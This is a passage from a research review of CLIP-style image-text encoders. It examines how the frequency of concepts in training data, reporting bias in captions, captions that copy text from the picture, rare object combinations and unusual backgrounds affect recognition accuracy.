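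Udandarao and colleagues also used the two sets of labels to estimate how often captions fail to match their images. They called a pair misaligned if its caption and image shared none of the 4,029 concepts. By this definition, 5.3% of pairs were misaligned in LAION-400M, about 17% in both CC-3M and CC-12M, and 36.5% in YFCC-15M. They got similar figures when they checked 200 random pairs from each dataset by hand, including 7% for LAION-400M and 40.5% for YFCC-15M. LAION's figure is probably low partly because its pairs were filtered with CLIP. YFCC-15M's captions come from Flickr users, who often write about the occasion of a photograph instead of its contents.

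Low misalignment is only weak evidence that captions describe their images well, because an image and its caption count as aligned if they share a single concept. For example, a picture of a dog in a costume with the caption "my dog" counts as aligned, although the caption provides no training signal for representing the costume.

### Rare concepts in newer encoders

Udandarao and colleagues built a test set called Let It Wag! with 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, including eggnog, gyromitra (a fungus), the tropical kingbird and many aircraft models. The median concept has about 98 matching image-text pairs in that dataset. The researchers collected pictures from after January 2023 to limit overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand.

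Across 40 CLIP-style models, accuracy was well below that on ImageNet. The table shows results, in per cent, for ViT-B/16 encoders trained on different data.

| Training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private data | 68.3 | 37.9 |
| LAION-400M | 67.0 | 39.1 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 70.8 | 46.5 |
| DataComp | 73.5 | 52.9 |
| WebLI (Google, private) | 78.5 | 54.6 |
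| DataComp, filtered by a trained network | 76.2 | 56.6 |

An encoder trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs scores 7.4 points higher on the rare concepts than one trained on LAION's, and 3.8 points higher on ImageNet. The larger gain on rare concepts is consistent with MetaCLIP's cap on the number of pairs for common words, although the two datasets also filter captions differently. The cap doesn't add images of rare concepts, and Parashar and colleagues point out that over half of the entries on MetaCLIP's list have fewer than 50 pairs.

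The gap is smaller for larger models. A large encoder trained on the filtered DataComp data scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on Let It Wag!, and the second score is higher than that of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. These 40 models predate SigLIP 2, but *Concept-pedia* (2025) reported that current models that excel on ImageNet still struggle on a test of thousands of more varied concepts.

The best evidence that frequency itself matters comes from experiments that change it. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) grouped training images by appearance, then drew more often from small groups and less often from large ones. Compared with giving every image an equal chance of selection, this raised accuracy on Let It Wag! from 36.2% to 46.5% and on ImageNet from 66.2% to 69.2%, with the same amount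 of training on DataComp data. Ghosh and colleagues also improved results on Let It Wag! by filling each batch with a more even mix of labelled concepts.

Liang and colleagues also redrew the frequency plot for ImageNet, using LAION-400M captions and 25 narrow groups of 40 classes each. Accuracy still tended to rise with frequency, but some groups did not fit the trend, and some frequent classes had low accuracy. Averages over wide groups, like those in the earlier plots, hide much of this variation. As of 2026, the evidence shows that accuracy tends to rise with frequency across many concepts, but the frequency of a particular concept is a poor guide to how well encoders recognise it.

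### Rare things and rare names

The night snake is one of the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION. CLIP models with an average ImageNet accuracy of 60–80% score below 10% on it and on more than ten other classes. Parashar and colleagues also found that two chatbots, GPT-4V and LLaVA, failed to recognise the snake, and that two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, failed to draw it.

In other cases only the name is rare. ImageNet has a class called "cash machine", but captions in LAION use "ATM" about ten times as often. Parashar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for synonyms of every class name, discarded those that the text encoder might confuse with another class, and used the most frequent one that remained. Average accuracy across eight datasets rose from 62.6% to 66.0%. The gain was large for flowers (68.0% to 76.6%) and small for ImageNet (62.9% to 63.6%).

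The new names changed the text embeddings but not the image embeddings, so for the pictures that the encoder now labelled correctly, the earlier failure was in matching the image to an unfamiliar name. Let It Wag! must contain some failures of this kind, because its concepts include the thorn apple and the bank swallow, which LAION's captions more often call datura and sand martin.

Rare classes do not clearly gain more from better names than other classes do. Across nine datasets, the least frequent fifth of classes gained 4.4 points and the others 2.1, but much of the difference comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. EuroSAT has only ten classes, so its least frequent fifth is two classes, which together gained 18 points. Without EuroSAT, the average gains are 2.6 and 2.5 points. A common synonym may also help by being less ambiguous. The name "thorn apple", for example, could reasonably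 refer to a fruit.

### Difficulty, image quality and what the embeddings contain

Many of the rare concepts in these tests are hard to recognise for reasons other than rarity. Let It Wag! has many small brown birds and variants of the same airliner, while ImageNet includes plenty of visually distinctive objects. A fair comparison would need common concepts that are as hard to tell apart as the rare ones, and Let It Wag! has no such control group.

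Parashar and colleagues' results for individual datasets suggest that the difficulty of the recognition task matters a lot. In a test of 200 bird species, a model trained on LAION-400M recognised the least frequent fifth with 40.1% accuracy and the others with 69.1%. In a test of 101 dishes, accuracy was slightly higher for the least frequent fifth (82.5%) than for the others (80.4%). Rare dishes can be distinctive, and even the rarest may appear in enough training pictures for the model to learn them. The relation between frequency and accuracy did not hold for textures, which the researchers attribute to overlapping labels such as "dotted" and "polka dotted".

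Names that occur frequently in training data are often ambiguous. Udandarao and colleagues found that accuracy dipped for some of the most frequent concepts in the two smallest datasets, including words like "watch", "bear" and "fly". "Dog" is a different problem, because it covers so many breeds that accuracy depends heavily on which pictures the test uses.

The tagging model might create part of the correlation. If RAM++ has trouble recognising visually difficult concepts, it will undercount them in the training images. CLIP will probably have trouble with the same concepts, so low counts will coincide with low accuracy regardless of how often the concepts actually occur. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the trend also appears with counts from captions alone.

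Image quality can matter more than how often a concept appears in the training data. EuroSAT's satellite images are blurry, while the few in LAION are much sharper. Parashar and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of images retrieved from LAION. It reached 15.6% accuracy on EuroSAT, compared with 51.5% for ordinary zero-shot classification.

The same experiment had the opposite result on other datasets. With a frozen encoder and a classifier trained on at most 500 retrieved pictures per class, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 33.1% for aircraft and from 63.8% to 73.1% for birds. The embeddings therefore contained information about these classes that classification with text prompts did not use. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues report a similar gap for a CLIP model trained on CC-12M, which scored 32.4% on ImageNet with text prompts and 58.7% with a linear classifier.

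So a low zero-shot score is poor evidence that an encoder lacks a feature, and a successful linear classifier doesn't prove that it has one. A direction that separates one airliner from 99 other aircraft may respond just as strongly to buses or bridges, and may blend many features for engines, windows and tails. Counts of single concepts in the training data are even weaker evidence about features for combinations of concepts, although *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that they help to predict accuracy on combinations of objects.

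Research on language models has linked frequency to representations more directly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) tested whether a model represents the relation between the two terms of a fact, such as "the capital of France is Paris", as a linear map. The more often the terms of such facts appeared together in the training text, the better a linear map described the relation. The equivalent count is harder to obtain for an image encoder, because a picture can clearly show a concept that its caption doesn't mention.

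## What people write about ordinary and unusual pictures

Contrastive training rewards an encoder for detecting a costume only if people write differently about dogs in costumes than about other dogs. People follow fairly regular habits in what they write. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers follow four maxims: give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what you have evidence for (quality), stay on the subject (relevance), and be clear (manner). The owner of a plain terrier has little reason to write "dog" under its photograph, since anyone can see that, and may write "Biscuit at six months" instead. If Biscuit is wearing a pumpkin costume, the costume is probably the reason for the photograph, and the owner is more likely to mention it.

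The resulting gap between what is there and what people write down is called reporting bias. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme studied it in written text in 2013. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from their work, that the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe". People leave out the obvious and pick out the unusual. Research on captions has mostly studied the omissions, but the explanation of costumed-dog features depends more on what people pick out.

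### Omission as a property of the picture

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs in which crowd workers marked the objects and wrote captions. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared the captions with the marked objects for 73 kinds of object. The captions mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. Many of the unmentioned objects were small, but size doesn't explain every omission. In one of the paper's examples, people described a yellow Vespa as yellow but didn't mention the color of yellow bananas.

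A classifier trained on such captions learns to predict what people would mention, which is not quite the same as what is in the picture. Misra and colleagues therefore split the prediction in two:

$$P(\text{mentioned}\mid x)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}}P(\text{mentioned}\mid z,x)\,P(z\mid x)$$

Here z is 1 if the thing is in picture x and 0 otherwise. The split raised average precision from 34.0% to 36.3% in predicting 1,000 common caption words, and adding the same number of parameters without the split did not help. What a caption omits is therefore partly predictable from the picture.

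CLIP's loss has no such split. Its ideal score depends on how probable a caption is given the image, which reflects the writer's choice of what to mention. If people left out "yellow" equally often for every yellow thing, the omission rate would cancel out of the PMI between the word and those pictures, although fewer pairs would reward the encoder for detecting yellow. When the rate depends on the picture, it doesn't cancel, and the loss rewards the encoder for representing whether the yellow is worth mentioning.

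Captions of the same picture also vary a lot in detail. *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* (Desai, Nickel and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph that one person might caption "a cat and a dog playing in the street" and another "exhausted doggo". Only the first caption trains the encoder to represent the cat, because the second doesn't mention it.

### Position, number, negation and time

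Kamath and colleagues used Grice's maxims to predict four kinds of information that captions would lack. People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because mentioning the positions would suggest that they matter. They write "a group of cats" because it takes less effort than "six cats". They don't write "there are no parrots" under a picture of a cat and a dog, or mention that a ball shown in mid-air will later fall.

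To test this, they searched LAION-2B for keywords such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before". They checked 100 matches of each type by hand to estimate how often the word described something visible. In "jeans under $25", for instance, "under" doesn't describe a position. They also tested how well OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP trained on LAION, choose the right caption for a picture from a short list. The table shows the range across five model sizes.

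| | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with a keyword (%) | 0.3 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Estimated true occurrence (%) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| OpenCLIP accuracy (%) | 26.0–30.6 | 43.4–64.1 | 11.5–13.2 | 52.0–59.0 |
| Chance (%) | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

The models scored well above chance only on counting, the most common of the four in the captions. That result may overstate their ability, because the counting pictures came from LAION. The negation scores are below chance because the models ignore "not". In that test, three of the four captions wrongly deny something true of the object, such as "not red" for a red car, and a model that ignores "not" gives those three higher scores than the correct caption.

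Larger models and datasets did little to fix this. Across 32 OpenCLIP models, trained on 80 million to 2 billion pairs, more computation did not improve spatial or temporal accuracy and barely improved negation, where the error rate stayed near 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Kamath and colleagues also tested a model trained with captions translated into English from other languages. It did worse than the equivalent English-only model on three of the tests and four points better on negation. They conclude that speakers of all languages leave these details out of captions, but the accuracy of one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

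Rarity can't be the whole explanation either. A share of 0.1% of LAION-2B is still about 2 million captions. The typical concept in Let It Wag! has only about 98 pairs in LAION-400M, yet encoders trained on that dataset recognise many of those concepts. Kamath and colleagues suggest two further reasons. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so the examples share no single visual pattern. Such words also tend to accompany a description that already distinguishes the picture from the others in its batch, so learning them does little to reduce the loss. Neither problem applies much to a dog costume, which has a recognisable look and is often the most distinctive thing in the picture.

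### What instructions change

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether people leave these details out by choice. They paid writers to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three were the instructions used for COCO and for the training data of the chatbots LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo (whose caption set is called PixMo). The fourth was new and asked for all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

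| Kind of information | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The photographs were the same throughout, so the differences come from the instructions and the writers. People can supply these details when asked, but the rise in temporal descriptions from 2% to 44% overstates how much they leave out by default, because COCO's instructions told writers not to describe what might have happened before or after. When writers followed the COCO instructions but had to write at least 50 words, spatial descriptions and counts became about twice as common, but none of the 50 captions contained a negation or a reference to time.

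In a first test of whether better descriptions would help a model, Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on 26,000 examples. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% when 39% of the examples involved counting, but only to 50.7% when 6.9% did. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions about pictures, and LLaVA-1.5 generates text, so the result is weak evidence about how captions affect a contrastive encoder.

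Models write captions differently from people. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, and Kamath and colleagues found that many of the counts and positions in that text were wrong. *NOBODY Was There* (2026) compared captions that 22 open models and human writers gave to scenes without people. The models mentioned a person in 48.8% of their captions, and the human writers in 12.5%. An encoder trained on machine captions would therefore learn from a different pattern of omissions and additions. Retraining experiments have tested the effects of rewritten captions directly.

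### Why yellow bananas cause less trouble

Kamath and colleagues set colour aside, although people also leave it out when they describe pictures, because colours combine with objects in a regular way. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour. A model can therefore learn "yellow" from other things and "banana" from bananas, and handle "yellow banana" even if people seldom write it.

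For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". A colour word comes before the name in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. In a collection of questions about pictures, the figures are 0.7% and 2.6%.

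Paik and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the crowd workers' colour ratings from CLIP's representations of short phrases such as "a photo of an apple". For objects that were not in the network's training data, the average correlation with the ratings was 0.64, compared with 0.55 and 0.54 for the best versions of two language models trained only on text. CLIP had apparently learned typical colours that its captions seldom state. This makes sense, because most of the pictures that its text encoder must match with "banana" are yellow. An encoder can represent a typical property that captions leave out if the property reliably appears with something that they name.

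However, the experiment tested CLIP's knowledge of words, not its ability to tell a yellow banana from a green one in a picture. CLIP's advantage over text-only models may also depend on how large those models are. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that the much larger language models PaLM and GPT-3 matched human judgements of typical colour far better than small ones, so increasing a model's size can overcome some kinds of reporting bias even without pictures.

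### How often people name the unusual

Kamath and colleagues show that encoders do badly on things people leave out. A further claim is that encoders develop features for unusual things because people mention them so often. This can only be true if people name unusual properties more often than ordinary ones, and experiments on speech strongly support this condition.

In *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015) showed Dutch students six objects on a screen and asked them to describe one so that a listener could find it. No two objects were of the same kind, so the noun alone, such as "the tomato", was always enough. Speakers still mentioned the colour of 75.3% of atypically coloured objects, compared with 14.3% of typically coloured ones. In an earlier experiment with 42 combinations of object and colour, speakers named a colour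 less often the more typical it was (correlation −0.86). The researchers used a computer model of visual salience to check that the atypical colours were not simply brighter or higher in contrast. They also describe an earlier study of shape and material, in which speakers who had to mention a property to identify an object preferred the atypical one, for example that a key was wooden.

The size of the effect varies a lot with language and circumstances. Rubio-Fernández (2016) found in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?* that Spanish speakers doing a similar task never mentioned typical colours and mentioned atypical ones only 14% of the time. Speakers who were warned that earlier participants had caused misunderstandings mentioned atypical colours 67% of the time, but still never mentioned typical ones. One likely reason for the difference from Dutch is that Spanish adjectives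 usually follow the noun, so the listener may find the object before hearing its colour.

According to *Pragmatic factors in image description* (van Miltenburg, 2016), people describing photographs often use a negation when a picture departs from what they expect. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports that English, Dutch and German writers all used negations to describe a man with two prosthetic legs, saying he had no legs. This could make unusual absences harder for CLIP to represent. A costume has its own noun, but a missing leg usually calls for a word like "no" or "without". If CLIP treats these words as it treats "not", the caption will mostly match pictures of legs.

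The factorisation theory of Zhang, Wang and Wang can be used to estimate how much naming unusual colours could matter. Suppose that one banana in twenty is blue, and that people name the colour of blue and yellow bananas as often as Westerbeek and colleagues' speakers named atypical and typical colours, respectively. If the captions are otherwise alike, the singular value for the distinction between blue and yellow bananas is 0.86. If people named blue only as often as yellow, it would be 0.38, and an encoder with limited dimensions would be much more likely to drop the distinction.

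Even so, a distinction that survives may not become a compound feature. That would require words that people use for the combination and not for its parts, as with "parade" and the costumed dogs. The speech experiments can't show whether such words exist, because nearly all the descriptions had the form "the tomato" or "the yellow tomato".

It is also uncertain how well the speech results carry over to alt-text. The speakers had a listener in front of them and one object to identify, while someone who writes alt-text may be aiming at a search engine. Shops state ordinary properties because customers search for them, which may partly explain why "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. None of these studies measured how often web captions mention a costume when the dog in the picture is wearing one. One could estimate this by running an image tagger on LAION's dog pictures and comparing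 the tags with the captions, much as Udandarao and colleagues did for single concepts.

### Captions that copy text from the picture

Many web images contain words, and their captions often repeat those words. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly 2 billion LAION-2B images and found text in 54.6% of them. In about a third of all image-caption pairs, the caption shared at least one word with the text in the image. Exact copies made up 15% of caption words, and allowing for misread letters raised the figure to 30%.

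LAION's filter probably made this more common. OpenAI's CLIP gave pairs with text in the image an average similarity of 0.336, compared with 0.322 for pairs without. When Lin and colleagues digitally painted over the text, the average fell to 0.297, but painting over areas of similar shape elsewhere lowered it only to 0.326. Even with the text removed, the average was above the filter's cut-off of 0.28, so many of these pairs would have passed anyway, but the copied words made them more likely to pass.

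Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on subsets of 3 million pairs each to see how such captions affect an encoder. These are the results for one convolutional image encoder.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4 |
| No text in the image | 22.8 |
| Text in every image | 7.1 |
| Text in every image, no caption words copied | 19.3 |
| Text in every image, at least 30% of caption words copied | 3.1 |
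| Text in every image, all caption words copied | 1.2 |

Text in the image did little harm when the caption used other words, but accuracy collapsed when the caption repeated the text, presumably because the encoder could then match the pair by reading alone. The comparison is imperfect because captions that copy text often belong to book covers, posters and slides, which contain fewer of the objects in ImageNet. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that what an encoder learns depends on how captions relate to images, as well as on the images themselves.

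The models trained on captions that copied words from the images also became good at reading. Lin and colleagues tested this by rendering single words on blank backgrounds and measuring how similar the models rated each image and its word. The average similarity was 0.368 for an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B and 0.163 for a model they trained on 107 million image-caption pairs with no detected text in the images. Their model reached 52.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 66.6% for the OpenCLIP model, which was trained on about twenty times as much data.

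Some captions for unusual concepts copy text printed in the image, so counting captions that contain the word "costume" overstates how much an encoder could learn about what costumes look like. If a shop prints "Pumpkin Dog Costume" across a photograph and uses the same words as alt-text, the encoder can match the photograph to the alt-text without detecting the dog or the costume. A feature that seems to represent costumes might therefore respond partly to the printed word.

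### Variety behind a plain caption

Short captions also have an advantage. Shirali and Hardt (2025), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet by searching LAION-400M's captions without looking at the pictures. They kept a picture if its caption contained a class name and was close enough in meaning to the class's dictionary definition, so that "puma" would find the animal and not the shoe brand. This produced 822,000 images in 915 classes.

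In almost two-thirds of the classes, the new images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, as measured by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on ImageNet, while CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only about 2 points. This comparison somewhat favours CLIP, because Shirali and Hardt used its text encoder to select the captions.

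Their explanation is that a caption holds much less information than a picture. Selecting pictures by a caption that contains only the word "beagle" doesn't restrict the pose, setting or lighting, so the selected pictures should be about as varied as beagle pictures in general. ImageNet's annotators looked at each candidate picture before accepting it, and they tended to agree on the typical ones. Consistent with this, versions of a later ImageNet test set on which annotators agreed less were more like the LAION images.

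The effect of omission therefore depends on what people leave out. Suppose that many beagles in LAION are upside down, half hidden or asleep in a sink, and that people caption them only "beagle". Contrastive training then rewards the encoder for giving all of them similar embeddings, which should help it recognise beagles in odd positions but does not reward it for representing the positions themselves. If people do write "asleep in the sink", training rewards the encoder for keeping that information. On this account, encoders should have more features for unusual things that people like to name, such as costumes, than for odd poses and camera angles. This prediction comes from the training rule and the habits of caption writers, and neither Kamath and colleagues nor Shirali and Hardt looked inside an encoder to test it.

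The annotators' preference for typical pictures also affects SAEs fitted to ImageNet, like the one Dreyer and colleagues used. Such an SAE may have few directions for unusual content even if the encoder represents much of it.

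## Recognition tests on rare combinations, settings and poses

Dogs and surfboards are common in web pictures, but dogs on surfboards are not. An encoder that represents the two separately should recognise each in such a picture even if it never trained on the pair. If recognition depends on training pictures of the pair, a rare combination should cause errors even when both parts are common. Two studies from 2025 compared CLIP's accuracy with counts from its training data and reached opposite conclusions. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Thaddäus Wiedemer, Yash Sharma and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns objects independently and recombines them easily. Qu and Xie concluded that it struggles to separate objects and to cope with new combinations.

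### Combinations that never occur in training

Wiedemer and colleagues used two collections of captioned everyday photographs, Flickr-1K (1,000 photographs) and COCO-5K (5,000 photographs). In text-to-image retrieval, the encoder embeds a caption and ranks all the photographs by their similarity to it. In image-to-text retrieval, it embeds a photograph and ranks the captions. The main score is recall, here the share of queries with a correct match among the top ten results.

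The researchers used a list of 945 nouns that Udandarao and colleagues had compiled from these captions. They also used the same counting method, which counts an object only if it appears in both the caption and the picture. They treated a test sample as a new combination if each of its objects occurs in at least one training pair but no pair contains all of them. Depending on the training set, 17–44% of text-to-image samples and 89–98% of image-to-text samples were new combinations. The image-to-text figures are high because photographs contain many background objects that captions mention only occasionally.

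Recall for new combinations was about the same as for known ones in text-to-image retrieval, and slightly lower but still high in image-to-text retrieval. The results covered convolutional and transformer encoders trained on five datasets, one of them made up of computer-generated images.

Recall depended on how common the individual objects were. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised this with a geometric mean:

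$$f_{\text{avg}}(x)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here f(oᵢ) is the number of training pairs that contain the i-th of the sample's n objects. Recall rose with this average for both new and known combinations, and levelled off only for the best models, where it was close to 100%. If dogs have 1,000,000 pairs and banjos have 100, the average for a dog with a banjo is 10,000. Making either object ten times as common would raise the average equally, but dogs would need 9 million more pairs and banjos only 900. The paper therefore recommends balancing how often objects occur.

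The geometric mean comes from a simple model of retrieval in which the encoder recognises the dog and the banjo separately and succeeds only if it recognises both. Recognising the objects separately, without representing the pair, is often enough in a small collection. If 200 of 5,000 photographs show dogs and 100 show surfboards, about four would show both by chance, so an encoder that only added up the evidence for each object could put all four in the top ten.

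The definition of a new combination is also lenient. A caption that names a man, a dog, a frisbee and a bench counts as new if no training example contains all four, even if all six pairs of these objects are common in the training data. Samples with more objects are more likely to count as new, and they may also be easier to match, since few other photographs fit a caption that names many things. That ease could hide a real penalty for unfamiliar combinations. A joint count of zero also doesn't show that the objects never appeared together in a training picture, because the count ignores any object that the picture shows but its caption leaves out.

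### Pairs that rarely share a caption

Qu and Xie measured how strongly words are associated in LAION-400M's captions by calculating the PMI of each pair of the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times. Their formula divides by the size of the vocabulary instead of the number of captions, which lowers every value by the same amount, so only differences between values matter. "Banana" and "breakfast" have a PMI of −17.9, while "rifle" and "muffin" have a PMI of −23.0. Relative to chance, the first pair therefore shares a caption about 160 times as often as the second.

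Qu and Xie then selected 200,000 pairs in which one word names an ImageNet class and the other, the accessory, does not. For each pair, the language model Llama 3.1 wrote a one-sentence scene and the image generator Flux.1-dev drew it. They called the result GenPairs. CLIP chose the class in each image from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. A small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 percentage points less accurate on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Because each answer is either right or wrong, this must be a correlation between averages over groups of images. It indicates a smooth trend, but PMI could still predict individual answers poorly.

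CLIP correctly labelled a picture of a banana at breakfast, but it labelled a picture of butter dripping onto a music speaker "joystick". The accessory word, here "breakfast" or "butter", is never an ImageNet category, so CLIP can't simply have named the accessory instead of the main object. Larger models narrowed the accuracy gap between common and rare combinations only slightly, from 14.8 points in the smallest of four models trained on LAION-400M to 13.4 in the largest.

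The rarity of single words probably doesn't explain the gap. Two words that each occur in 10,000 of 400 million captions would share 0.25 captions by chance, so their PMI can't be far below zero even if they never appear together. If each word occurred in a million captions, they would share 2,500 by chance, and their PMI would be very low if they never appeared together. The pairs with the lowest PMI therefore consist of common words, and encoders generally recognise common things better.

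The pictures themselves are a more serious problem, because the scenes also become stranger when the pairs are unusual. In one low-PMI scene, CLIP labelled a nautilus shell a night snake, but the shell sits on a fence in a moonlit landscape and may well be small and dark. Qu and Xie judged the generated pictures realistic even for low-PMI pairs, but they did not hold the size or lighting of the main object constant.

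A second experiment, ImageNet-Paste, avoids much of this problem. Qu and Xie pasted a small cut-out of the accessory, at most a tenth of the photograph's size, at a random place in a real ImageNet photograph. The main object was unchanged except where the cut-out covered it. The gap between high and low PMI was still 10 points, and the correlation was 0.75. However, an accessory with a high PMI may directly support the right answer. For example, "puppy" is not an ImageNet class, so it would seem to qualify as an accessory for "spaniel", and pasting a puppy beside a spaniel adds a second dog.

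Fine-tuning the encoder on such edited photographs reduced the gap on new edited photographs from 10 points to 1. But on GenPairs, this encoder performed about as well as one fine-tuned on unedited photographs. It may have learned to ignore small pasted objects without getting better at separating two objects in an ordinary scene.

The trend also appears with unedited photographs, although only in chatbots. Qu and Xie tested versions of LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that uses CLIP as its image encoder, on questions about photographs. They scored each question by the average PMI of the words in the question and its answer. With a LAION-trained encoder, accuracy differed by 15 points between high-PMI and low-PMI questions on each of two benchmarks. With OpenAI's encoder, the gaps were 10 and 13 points. LLaVA's language model has also learned which words often appear together, so it may account for part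 of the trend.

### Why the two studies disagree

An encoder with no features for combinations could produce both results. Suppose it represents the class object by direction **a** and the accessory by direction **b**, each of length one, and that a picture of both has the embedding **a** + **b**, rescaled to length one. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, the picture's similarity to a label that names only the class object is

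$$s=\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

A caption that names both objects also has the embedding **a** + **b**, rescaled in the same way, so its similarity to the picture is 1 for any value of c. Retrieval with full captions would therefore work equally well for familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

The choice of a single label does depend on c. For unrelated objects, such as a speaker and butter, c is about 0 and the correct label scores 0.71. For associated objects, such as a speaker and a cable, c might be 0.3, and the score rises to 0.81 because the accessory also supports the correct label. A wrong label with similarity 0.8 to the class object and 0.25 to the accessory would score 0.74 when the two objects are unrelated, which beats the correct label, but only 0.65 when they are associated.

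Contrastive training should produce this kind of overlap, because the ideal score for a picture and a caption is their PMI, and pictures of cables often have captions that mention speakers. The encoder would then be using the surroundings as evidence, which usually works on web pictures. If so, the PMI effect would come from associations between separate directions and would give no reason to expect compound features. This is a toy calculation that neither study tested.

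The two measures of rarity also pick out different pairs of objects. In a training set of 3 million image-caption pairs, two objects that each appear in 1,000 of them would appear together 0.33 times on average by chance. So if they never appear together, that doesn't show that they co-occur less often than chance predicts, and their PMI is not especially low. Some of the new combinations that Wiedemer and colleagues tested may be of this kind. Qu and Xie's lowest PMI values are for pairs such as "rifle" and "muffin", which are both common but hardly ever appear in the same caption.

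ImageNet-Paste partly tests whether the type of picture matters. It uses real photographs and still shows a 10-point gap, so generated images can't be the whole explanation. However, a butter dish pasted into a street scene is stranger than anything in Flickr-1K or COCO-5K, so the pasted pictures don't show whether CLIP has trouble with new combinations in plausible scenes. Neither study varied the task or the measure of rarity. A follow-up could vary the task by using GenPairs for retrieval with captions that name both objects, or vary the measure by sorting Wiedemer and colleagues' new combinations by their lowest pairwise PMI and checking whether recall falls as PMI falls.

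The words "dog" and "costume" probably often appear in the same captions, which would give dogs in costumes an advantage in both tests. But another label can still partly fit a particular picture. For example, ImageNet has a class for jack-o'-lanterns, which a terrier in a pumpkin costume partly resembles.

### Animals against unusual backgrounds

Surroundings can help recognition in the same way as an accessory. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested a small LAION-trained CLIP model on animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. They labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they called the background with the highest accuracy "easy" and the one with the lowest "hard", and they kept only animals for which the two differed by more than 5 points. Their test set, CounterAnimal, has 45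 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

The table gives results for other encoders and for two classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, in per cent.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
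| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's private data | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| Classifier, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Classifier, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

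Drops are smaller for larger encoders and for those trained on more carefully filtered data, but training ViT-B/16 on five times as many LAION pairs hardly changed its result. The 30-point drop in the first row overstates the problem, because Wang and colleagues chose the groups using this model's own errors. The comparison with ImageNet classifiers also favours the classifiers, since the researchers deliberately looked for backgrounds that cause trouble for CLIP rather than the classifiers. They did this because earlier tests had targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers.

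The hard backgrounds are not necessarily rare in the training data. Wang and colleagues chose them by accuracy and did not count how often they appear in LAION. Vultures, for example, often sit in trees, where they may be hard to recognise because branches hide part of them or their wings are folded.

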